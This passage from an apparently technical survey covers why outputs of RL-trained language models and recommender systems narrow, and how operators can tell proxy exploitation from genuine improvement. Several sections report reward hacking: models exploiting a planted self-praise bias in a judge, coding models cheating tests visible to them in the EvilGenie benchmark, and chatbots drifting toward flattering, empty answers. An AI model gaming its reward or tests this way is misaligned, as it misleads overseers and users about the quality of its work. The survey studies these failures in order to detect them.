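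Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that for any fixed penalty of this type, a large enough lead in reward relative to β gives nearly all the probability to one strategy. With four equally common strategies, a lead of 5β is enough to give one of them 98% of the probability. In their experiments on models that learned from automatically checked answers, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, with and without such penalties. Before the drop, there was a rise in a measure of how similarly the model's different attempts were driving its updates. Concentration preceded failure in these runs, but Huang, Xu and Li attribute the failure to the loss of alternative strategies rather than to an error in the reward.

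### Narrowing without any signal from the proxy

Narrowing can also come from the mechanics of training. Many algorithms clip their updates, which limits how far a batch of training examples can move the probability of a word. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn or exploit. They prove that, under conditions typical of language models, limiting increases in probability lowers entropy, while limiting decreases raises it. Changing these limits could therefore narrow or widen a chatbot's outputs while its proxy stayed the same.

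Weak exploration is a more familiar explanation for narrowing. A system that rarely tries new outputs can settle on the first good one it finds and never learn that others are just as good. Sinha and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. In their grid experiment, they gave every method an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but GRPO still favored one region. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the same algorithm covered all four regions. This is good evidence that the training objective can cause narrowing by itself, but the grid was a simple artificial task, and live systems may well explore too little.

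Systems can also get worse as their outputs become more diverse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the clipping limits and found that performance on mathematics problems declined both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

### The observation that identifies an error

What distinguishes exploitation from improvement is the true value of the outputs that gained share. If the proportions of different inputs stay fixed, the change in mean true value is

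Σ_y (p_new(y) − p_old(y)) · v(y)

Under the faulty proxy in the first example, D's gain of 58 percentage points adds 0.29 to mean true value, and the losses of A, B and C subtract 0.51, for a net fall of 0.22. Patterns whose shares barely changed contribute almost nothing to this fall, so the operator can spend a limited budget for expert reviews or follow-up surveys on the few patterns that grew or shrank most.

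A comparison of the dominant pattern with the patterns it displaced has to use similar inputs and a measure that does not share the proxy's error. If the dominant pattern has a higher proxy score but a lower true value, the proxy ranks the patterns wrongly, and a system that keeps favoring the dominant one is exploiting its proxy. If the dominant pattern has a higher true value, the narrowing has improved the average output, although some users may still miss the alternatives.

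Narrowing is more informative when the operator already knows that several outputs are equally good, as with requests for a first name for a character in a story. A better answer can't explain the narrowing there, so the remaining explanations are an error in the proxy, such as a bonus for familiarity, and side effects of training, such as drift or clipping. Scoring the competing outputs with the proxy can help distinguish these, since an error of this kind should give the favored output a higher score, while drift can occur even when all the scores are equal.

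The operator doesn't know the true values in advance for most inputs, and logs contain less and less evidence about the patterns that are disappearing. Measuring their value may require serving some of those patterns again to randomly chosen users.

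## Narrowing that is not exploitation

A system's outputs can narrow for at least four reasons that involve no error in its proxy. It may stop producing bad outputs, converge on a correct answer, or specialize by giving each type of input the few outputs that suit it. Its outputs may also become more alike when no optimizer is changing it at all. Each cause predicts something that an operator can check:

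| Cause | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Removal of bad outputs | The outputs that disappeared fail an independent quality check, and acceptable outputs are as varied as before |
| Convergence on a correct answer | Only one answer is right, and the outputs match a key that does not depend on the proxy |
| Specialization | Each input type keeps the patterns that serve it best, and would do worse with another type's patterns |
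| No optimizer at work | Outputs narrow while the model, its instructions and its settings stay fixed |

Outputs can narrow for several reasons at once, sometimes including exploitation, so an operator usually has to estimate how much each one contributes.

### Removal of bad outputs

Ordinary diversity measures count a system's failures as diversity, since gibberish differs from everything else. Quality-filtered diversity corrects this by counting only outputs that pass a validity check.

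Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a version called effective semantic diversity. For K outputs g_1 to g_K to the same prompt, it is

|{S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1}| / K

where V(g_k) is 1 if an output is valid and 0 if not, S(g_k) is its meaning, and the bars count the different meanings. They applied it to 108 programming prompts that specified a program's inputs but left its purpose open, with 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all the test inputs.

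Suppose 8 of a model's 32 programs run and 7 of those do different things. Its score is 7/32, or 0.22. After further training, 24 programs run and 12 do different things, so the score is 0.38. Duplicates are now much more common among the working programs, but a user who asks 32 times gets 12 different working programs instead of 7.

The real models showed this pattern. Shypula and colleagues compared models that had only imitated example answers (supervised fine-tuning) with models that had gone on to preference tuning, which favors the answers people prefer. The preference-tuned models' programs were 1.86 standard deviations less diverse by embedding distance but 0.77 standard deviations more diverse by effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs, they produced more duplicates, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to make up for it. On 100 creative writing prompts, with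 a language model judging both quality and similarity, the corresponding figures were −2.39 and +1.54.

Validity is a low bar in the programming test, because a program that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass. Shypula and colleagues also use a second version of the score, which compares outputs in pairs so that it depends less on sample size. This version counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 programs that crashed would score 0.52. Counting distinct valid meanings gives 1/32, or 0.03, so that method is safer for an operator who can keep the sample size fixed.

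### Several answers gathered into one

Answers can also become more alike because each one covers points that used to be spread across several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2, now an old model, before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. They drew five answers to each of 434 contested questions. Average vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, while average length rose from 37 words to 412. The original model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chatbot much more often presented both sides.

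On a smaller set of open-ended questions, the researchers checked whether the chatbot had lost useful material. When an original answer contained information missing from the chatbot's answer, the original tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that quality control and combining information into longer answers largely explain the drop in diversity.

An operator can test for gathering by comparing the claims in several answers to the same question from before and after an update. If the combined set of claims is the same size but each answer now contains more of it, gathering has occurred. If the combined set has shrunk, some claims no longer appear in any of the answers.

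The evidence that the longer answers were better comes from GPT-4, which judged both their helpfulness and whether they covered the original material. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that language models acting as judges are known to tend to prefer longer answers. Lake and colleagues argue that such biases should matter little when similar systems are compared by the same procedure, but this is doubtful when the answers differ elevenfold in length. A chatbot that has learned to pad its answers because its reward model favors length could also look much like one that has learned to give both sides.

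### Losses among correct outputs

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety is lost because wrong answers are removed and how much is lost among correct answers. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, which its developers published at each stage of training. One was the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

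The Think and Instruct lineages both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning stage, Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to storytelling, and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

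| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full lineages, the largest loss of diversity came from imitation, a stage with no reward to exploit. The examples seem to matter more than the method. Imitation training on Instruct's broader set of examples recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

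The RL-Zero result does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so they still gave many wrong answers, which could vary. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

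Wording often became more varied as meaning narrowed. For the Think model's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A monitor that counted only different phrases would have shown a large gain in diversity. A language model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this does not restore diversity. But their figures show an exception on three summarization tasks, where the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled and its summaries got much worse. This fits the idea that the narrowing came from removing bad outputs, since the diversity and the bad outputs returned together.

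For six tasks with checkable answers, they computed the average distance among all outputs, D_a, and among correct outputs only, D_c. The share of the loss that occurred among correct outputs is

(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a)

| Task | D_a, base | D_c, base | D_a, Instruct | D_c, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (text with format requirements) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
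| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

Karouzos and colleagues put this share at 83.4% on IFEval, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The share depends on how much variety the base model's wrong outputs added. On IFEval, its correct outputs were nearly as varied as all its outputs, because a format requirement leaves the content open, so removing the wrong ones could explain little of the loss. On the programming tasks, the wrong programs added a lot of variety, so removing them explains more of the loss.

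The exact percentages are doubtful. Applying the formula to the published averages gives 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP, depending on the lineage. The 38% for MBPP may actually be the share that came from removing wrong programs. The order of the three tasks is the same either way.

The averages for correct outputs are also hard to compare, because they include only prompts that produced at least two correct outputs. The base model was right less often, so its average covers fewer and probably easier prompts. An operator should compare two releases only on prompts where both produced enough correct outputs.

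A loss among correct outputs also depends on the measure. For Instruct's correct MBPP programs, embedding distance fell by 70%, but a measure of differences in program structure fell by only 25%. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines mathematical solutions and splits their average textual distance into

α · d_same + (1 − α) · d_different

where α is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and the two distances are averages for pairs with the same approach and with different ones. Suppose α rises from 50% to 80%, d_same rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and d_different stays at 0.40. Average distance rises from 0.25 to 0.28 even though the model is relying more on one approach. Something similar happened with DIVER, a training method meant to preserve diversity. Most of the variety it recovered was variation within the same approach.

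### Convergence on a correct answer

When a question has only one right answer, a good system should give it every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by which differences a user would care about. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A math problem has one correct result but can often be solved in several ways, so a model's convergence on that result does not explain why it has stopped using all but one method.

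In a user study, Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of answers meaningfully differed. The rank correlation between these judgments and embedding distance was 0.79 for creative writing but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer, though there were only 15 pairs of each type. For questions with one correct answer, it is better to extract the answer and compare it with a key than to measure the similarity of whole responses.

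The key is necessary because a system can also converge on a mistake. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. Think's answers to them were 79% less semantically diverse than the base model's, yet accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Taking the most common of 16 answers lowered Think's accuracy further, to 6.9%. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of correctness would have counted the drop in diversity as an improvement.

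When many answers are correct, convergence on one of them needs a different explanation. In one test in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), the vast majority of answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not the model was given the user's chat history. The paper shows how slight preferences can produce such a result. Whenever several next words would lead to a valid answer, a model that gives some of them more probability than others loses a little entropy, and the losses add up over the length of the answer. A loss of 0.05 nats at each of 50 such points leaves at most e^(−2.5), or 8%, of the diversity of a model that gives the valid words equal probability. An error in the proxy could cause these preferences, but so could ordinary training on text.

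### Specialization

The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats repetitive output as a failure in creative writing but notes that personalization can call for some sameness.

Spotify's home page mixes music, podcasts and audiobooks. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare et al., 2025) describes a system that learns the best mix for each user by time of day, day of the week and device. If a listener wants news podcasts on weekday mornings and music in the evening, she may see a narrower selection at each of those times while her recommendations over the whole week remain varied. In a live test, the system improved precision and engagement, particularly with podcasts and other underrepresented content.

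Engagement is itself a proxy, so this result does not establish that listeners were better off. Greater input dependence would support specialization, but exploits tailored to individual users also increase it. A more informative test is to give a few users the mix that the system learned for a different context and later ask how satisfied they were. The swap should lower their satisfaction if the original mix suited them, and make little difference if the system uses the same trick everywhere.

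### Narrowing with no optimizer at work

A model's outputs can also become repetitive while its weights stay fixed. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another with no task, topic or reward. Each copy saw recent messages and retrieved older ones, so earlier outputs became part of later inputs. They ran each of five models three times for 1,000 rounds, and ran many variations for 200 rounds.

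The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning stayed close to where it began. The average cosine distance between the first 10 rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.140 further from their starting points.

A conversation can stay close to its starting point and still be varied, so the Vendi Score divided by the number of texts (maximum 1) is more direct evidence of narrowing. It fell by 0.020 over the conversations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). On a similar measure, the models scored 0.313 below people, so most of their sameness was probably there from the beginning.

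None of 13 kinds of intervention reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 by about 36 but reduced the model's semantic diversity from 0.15 to 0.02. Rewarding a model for diversity made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. The model had exploited the diversity score, and the same could happen in other attempts to fix narrowing by optimizing such a score directly.

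A single model that read only its own output settled in a similar way, so the effect does not require several models. Kong and colleagues suggest that models repeat whatever is already common in the conversation, which makes it more common still. In one model, they found that components that copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not claim to have proved it. Most of the models had also been through preference tuning, so earlier optimization may have influenced where they settled.

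An operator of a chatbot with a long memory can compare how varied its responses to similar requests are early and late in conversations handled by the same release. If outputs narrow as these conversations get longer, retraining cannot be the cause. The repeated pattern may still be bad, because an exploit the model had already learned could spread through a conversation in the same way.

### When the judge shares the proxy's error

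Quality filtering fails if the judge makes the same mistake as the proxy. Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers are helpful, 30% are off-topic, and 20% are flattering but empty. After several updates, 20% are helpful and 80% are flattering. If the judge, like the proxy, accepts flattering answers, the share of valid answers appears to rise from 70% to 100%. An independent check that rejected them would show a fall from 50% to 20%.

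Separating wrong answers from correct ones would also mislead the operator. Entropy falls by 0.76 bits across all three kinds of answer, but by only 0.14 bits across the two kinds that the judge accepts. The operator would attribute more than 80% of the narrowing to the removal of bad outputs, although flattery had largely replaced helpful answers.

Judges often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model judged a less accurate one, it overestimated that model's accuracy because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

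A different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when the researchers told them to watch for likely causes of those errors. Human raters are not fully independent either if they share the preference for familiar text that reward models learn from people.

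The overlap is only partial. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that the training that makes a model's own writing more predictable barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges text. A model can therefore write in a narrow style without favoring that style much in others' work.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted known biases in the judge used for training, including one toward answers that praise themselves, and kept a second score without the planted bias. With the self-praise bias, the biased score kept rising while the clean one stalled or fell. A filter that used the biased judge would have accepted these answers as improvements. Some of the exploiting models declined little on Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbots, so a good result on a broad benchmark does not rule out exploitation.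 Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to no exploitation, possibly because the model rarely produced the favored behavior and so had little chance to learn that it raised the score.

A check is more useful when the system has had no chance to optimize for it. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding models, exploits could pass the tests visible to the model but almost always failed hidden tests of the same program. Some legitimate programs also failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, so someone has to review the failures before calling them exploits.

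Most chatbot requests have no hidden tests, so the operator has to rely on expert reviews. The experts should have information that the judge lacked, such as what the user did with the answer. If they reject the fastest-growing pattern much more often than other outputs the judge accepted, quality control does not explain its growth.

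## Recommender and ranking systems

Recommenders and rankers choose from a catalog, so their output concentration is easier to measure than a chatbot's. Most studies of these systems report this concentration in detail but hardly cover whether people benefit from what they see.

### Four levels of narrowing

Yang and colleagues, whose simulated toy store came up earlier, measure narrowing at four levels: the variety in one user's list, the similarity between different users' lists, the share of the catalog shown to at least one user, and how unequally exposure is spread across items. They measure the similarity between users' lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they contain the same items.

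The diversity of what each user consumes can rise while diversity across the platform falls. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users and four items, A, B, C and D. At first each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all of them to consume A and B equally, so each user goes from one item to two, while the number of items consumed across the platform drops from four to two.

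| Level | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's list | Entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Similarity between users | Average Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |
| Catalog reach | Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Inequality of exposure | Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.5 |

Each user now sees a wider range of items, but the platform as a whole recommends only half as many as before. By the entropy identity, pooled entropy is the sum of within-user entropy and input dependence. Within-user entropy rises from 0 bits to 1, but input dependence falls from 2 bits to 0, so pooled entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.

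Conversely, if all four users start by dividing their time equally among the four items and each then settles on a different one, within-user entropy falls from 2 bits to 0. Coverage stays at 100% and the Gini coefficient at 0, so an operator who monitored only total traffic would see no change.

It also matters whether a study measures what the system shows or what people choose. A user's choices can narrow to one kind of item even as the system shows her an increasingly varied list.

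### Simulated feedback loops

A recommender learns from choices it influenced, and experiments rarely follow this loop for years. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated the loop using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. The simulation started from six months of real data, then ran for two years with simulated customers who bought as often as the real ones had. For each purchase, a simulated customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without it. The recommender retrained every month on the resulting purchases.

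The researchers compared the final state at adoption rates from 0 to 100%. As adoption rose, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly. The average Gini coefficient within a customer's purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Customers in the bottom tenth by purchase volume hardly changed. For most recommenders, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated at the same time, as in the four-user example.

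The effect on similarity between customers depended on the algorithm. LightGCN raised similarity by as much as 110%, because at full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, reduced similarity by as much as 33%.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and added listening histories from the music site Last.fm. Higher adoption again generally went with more even individual consumption at the end of the simulation, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual consumption became steadily less even month by month, at every adoption rate.

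Both findings can be true because adoption mainly affected the level from which the decline started. These invented Gini coefficients, where higher means less even, have the same structure:

| Adoption rate | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The last month's figures suggest that recommendations make consumption more even, since 0.50 is lower than 0.60, but the trend in each row suggests that consumption is becoming less even.

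Comparing adoption rates at the same date estimates the effect of following the recommender, while tracking one run over time shows what an operator would see on a dashboard. Because these comparisons measure different things, Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory. The decline over time also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed the recommender, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. An operator who saw the same trend in a live service could easily blame the recommender for something users would have done anyway.

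The rules for simulated customers make some narrowing likely even without a recommender, because past favorites and bestsellers tend to reinforce themselves. When customers choose without a recommender, 40% of their options are the most popular items overall, 40% are their own most frequent past purchases, and 20% are random items they have never bought. Their scores for these options depend on an item's popularity, on how much and how evenly they have bought before, and on chance. Personal taste affects which items are options but not how their scores compare.

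The measure may also account for some of the decline. It covers a customer's whole history, which gets longer every month. Suppose someone always prefers coffee to tea and tea to cocoa. Her first two purchases might be one coffee and one tea, for a Gini coefficient of 0. After ten purchases, she might have six coffees, three teas and one cocoa, for a coefficient of 0.33, although her tastes haven't changed.

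Because the Gini coefficient measures only how evenly a customer's purchases are divided among the products she buys, it can also rise when she tries something new. If she has bought two products five times each and then buys a third once, her score goes from 0 to 0.24, as if her consumption had narrowed. On Last.fm, a recommender called SpectralCF led people to divide their listening more evenly among artists they already played, but didn't lead them to new ones.

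Similarity between Amazon customers increased over time at every adoption rate, and increased more when they followed recommendations more often. On Last.fm, similarity between users fell very slightly. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The 1,021 Amazon customers chose among 1,448 items, while the 366 Last.fm users chose among 9,254 artists, so the Last.fm users' choices were much less likely to overlap.

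Purchases could become highly concentrated. Under SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of total purchases on Amazon rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Among products sampled from one comparison, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

Neither study measures whether customers were better off, so neither can show that such changes did harm. The recommenders' accuracy at predicting real purchases is a poor substitute, but it at least shows that concentration and quality don't always change together. In tests on Amazon data before the 2026 simulation, the most accurate recommender covered 71% of items. SpectralCF was a little over half as accurate and covered 2%. ItemKNN was less accurate still but covered 61%, so an operator could not have ranked the three by accuracy from their coverage.

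### Recommenders that generate their choices

Most recommenders score items individually. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produces the codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. Yang and colleagues compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, in simulations of an office-supply store with about 5,000 shoppers and a toy store with about 20,000. In each of the 15 rounds, every shopper had to pick one of five recommended items and could not search for anything else or leave, which corresponds to an adoption rate of 100%.

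In the office store, the generative recommenders kept shoppers more distinct. The average Jaccard index ended at 0.064 for OneRec and 0.108 for TIGER, compared with 0.138 for Mamba4Rec and 0.223 for SASRec. But exposure became more unequal under all four recommenders in both stores. In the toy store, for example, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907 for SASRec and from 0.933 to 0.970 for TIGER.

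TIGER ended with the most unequal exposure in the toy store but also the least similar shoppers, with a Jaccard index of 0.014. Both can happen together because a small part of a large catalog can fill many different short lists. If a store showed only 358 of its 11,924 toys, all equally often, the Gini coefficient of exposure would be 0.97, yet two random lists of five would share only 0.07 items on average. An operator who compared users' lists would conclude that recommendations were well tailored, although 97% of the catalog was never shown.

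The codes can reveal narrowing that is hard to see in the items. In the office store, the entropy of TIGER's coarsest code fell by 54% over the 15 rounds, compared with 13% for its finest code. The ten most common coarse codes rose from 27% to 87% of recommendations. TIGER still varied its recommendations within a few broad regions of the catalog but recommended less and less from the others. A service with a generative recommender can easily log these codes and use them as ready-made output patterns, although they do not always match categories a person would recognize.

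Code diversity also depended on design choices unrelated to the proxy. After 15 rounds in the toy store, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters used 129 of the 256 coarse codes, while one with 0.5 billion used 63. Deriving the codes from purchase data instead of product descriptions made TIGER narrower in the office store, probably because it built existing popularity into the codes, but the same change reduced the loss of diversity in the finer codes for OneRec in the toy store.

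Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated shoppers against real behavior, and they ran each configuration only once. They also had no measure of satisfaction separate from the choices used for retraining. Popularity explains the growing inequality just as well as any error in the proxy does, because an early lead can keep an average toy ahead as easily as the best one.

### Podcasts on Spotify

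The best field evidence on individual and collective diversity comes from a two-week experiment in 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw ten podcasts on the app's home page. For the treatment group, a model picked the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic information. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country. The recommendations aimed only to increase podcast listening, and Holtz and colleagues report that personalization raised streams per user by 29%.

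Personalization's effect on individual diversity depends on which users are counted. Average entropy across podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the treatment group among users who played at least one podcast, but 21% higher across all users. Users who play nothing have an entropy of zero, and personalization increased the number who played something by 36%, so entropy rose above zero for many people.

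Neither number is a clean estimate of how listeners' habits changed. The 21% mostly reflects people starting to listen. The 11.5% comes from comparing groups of listeners that personalization had itself altered, since many in the treatment group would not have started otherwise. In another version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues use age, gender and account age to estimate the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and find that their entropy fell by 11.3%. This supports a real narrowing, though these people also streamed slightly fewer podcasts, which could lower entropy a little. Podcasts with several category labels also complicate the measure, because an episode with four labels counts as a quarter of a stream in each category, so a single play yields 2 bits of entropy.

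Diversity across users rose even though each listener's own listening had narrowed, the reverse of the four-user example. A measure of how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average rose by 6%. Streams were also spread more evenly among the top 1,000 podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

Listeners' tastes can fully explain this pattern. A list of demographic favorites gives many people the same podcasts, so replacing it with individual predictions should make listening differ more between people and give each person a more focused selection. A feedback loop, in which the system retrains on its past recommendations, cannot have caused the narrowing. Spotify computed the recommendations once, from data that preceded the experiment, and hid the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast.

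Holtz and colleagues leave open whether personalization made users better or worse off, so exploitation remains possible. They cite an earlier observational study in which Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave, but varied listening may simply be a sign of enthusiasm. The experiment's effects on listening and diversity shrank quickly after it ended, so it provides little evidence about lasting benefit. Even a precise measurement of the narrowing would not show Spotify whether listeners had benefited.

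Other recommenders have had the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues discuss an earlier retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or higher but reduced aggregate diversity. The results may differ partly because that experiment counted products and Spotify's counted categories. The effect also depends on what users would see otherwise. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate that replacing the company's recommender with a popularity-based one would lower engagement by 12% and make consumption less diverse.

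### Reward training at an online retailer

The Spotify experiment changed which information the recommender used. A 2026 test at the Chinese retailer JD.com bears more directly on over-optimization because it optimized a recommender harder against a reward model. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a generative recommender that had learned to predict users' next item and trained it further with GRPO. The reward came from the click predictions of a ranking model already in service. Users had clicked only on products the site had shown them, so the ranking model was less reliable on rare and new products.

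Training on the reward alone led to over-optimization. The average predicted-click reward for the top ten recommendations rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but those ten included the user's actual next item in only 10.4% of cases, down from 11.0%. The share of hallucinated recommendations rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. In other trials, more training data made the drop in accuracy worse. The next item is only a record of behavior, but it does not share all of the ranking model's errors, so it could expose some of them.

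Xu and colleagues' remedy, AdaGRPO, always trains on what users did next and adds the reward only when two conditions are both met. The recommender must be performing poorly on the example, and the ranking model must place the correct item near the top and unrelated items near the bottom. In a preliminary analysis, only about 12% to 13% of examples met both conditions. The final AdaGRPO model found the next item 11.6% of the time.

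The researchers tested AdaGRPO on live traffic, as well as a simpler method that always mixed the reward with ordinary training in fixed proportions:

| Change from its own control | Fixed mixture | AdaGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | −0.09% (not significant) | +0.27% |
| Time spent | +0.01% (not significant) | +0.23% |
| Product categories shown | +0.14% | +0.25% |
| Product categories clicked | +0.16% | +0.28% |

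The tests ran at different times against different controls, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The number of categories shown rose slightly in both tests, so training against a reward model does not necessarily narrow what users see.

This is weak evidence against the warning sign, because Xu and colleagues report no live test of the clearly over-optimized recommender and no offline measure of its diversity. We therefore cannot tell whether a count of categories would have revealed its decline. Like coverage, the count misses changes in balance. It rose for both methods with live results, whether or not engagement improved, so an operator could not have used it to tell them apart. More clicks and longer visits also do not establish that shoppers bought anything they were satisfied with.

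### Angry posts on Twitter

The clearest documented case of an engagement proxy favoring content that users did not endorse comes from Twitter. In 2023 its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports an audit of the algorithm with 806 American users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

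The algorithm selected tweets with more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24). Reading them made people feel worse about their opponents. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results, so the difference is unlikely to be due to how participants interpreted the tweets.

Users' tastes might also explain this result, since people might follow angry accounts or enjoy the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow. Comparing both feeds for the same person controls for much of the first possibility. To test the second, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, even though Twitter's randomized experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. For political tweets, the proxy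 therefore rewarded something that users did not say they valued.

Stated preference is also a proxy, since participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical feed from the tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with the person's own politics, which may not serve users well either.

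The audit lasted two weeks and mainly measured how common certain kinds of tweet were, so it does not show whether Twitter's feed was narrowing over time. A general diversity measure might have risen even as the algorithm pushed the feed toward one kind of tweet. Suppose angry political tweets made up 10% of a feed and the algorithm raised them to 30%. If tweets were sorted into angry political ones and all others, entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, because the favored kind started out rare. A chart of the share of angry tweets would clearly show the growth, but only if someone had thought to classify tweets by anger.

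Results differ when content is classified in other ways. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Twitter and outside academics that gave some users a chronological feed. Among about two million users, the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it favored extreme political groups. An operator who monitored only the prominence of extreme groups would have missed the anger that Milli and colleagues found.

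A more recent experiment changed how posts were ranked (Northwestern University, 2026). It compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to people who post extremely often. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts while people continued to enjoy the platform, which suggests that toxic posts were not there because users valued them. But that feed also directly demoted posts likely to be toxic and promoted constructive ones, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from reducing the dominance of a few authors.

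## Language and image generators

A generator doesn't select its outputs from a fixed catalog, so an operator may have to choose which patterns to count before knowing which one will dominate its outputs. The best-documented case from a deployed system involved a single word.

### OpenAI's goblins

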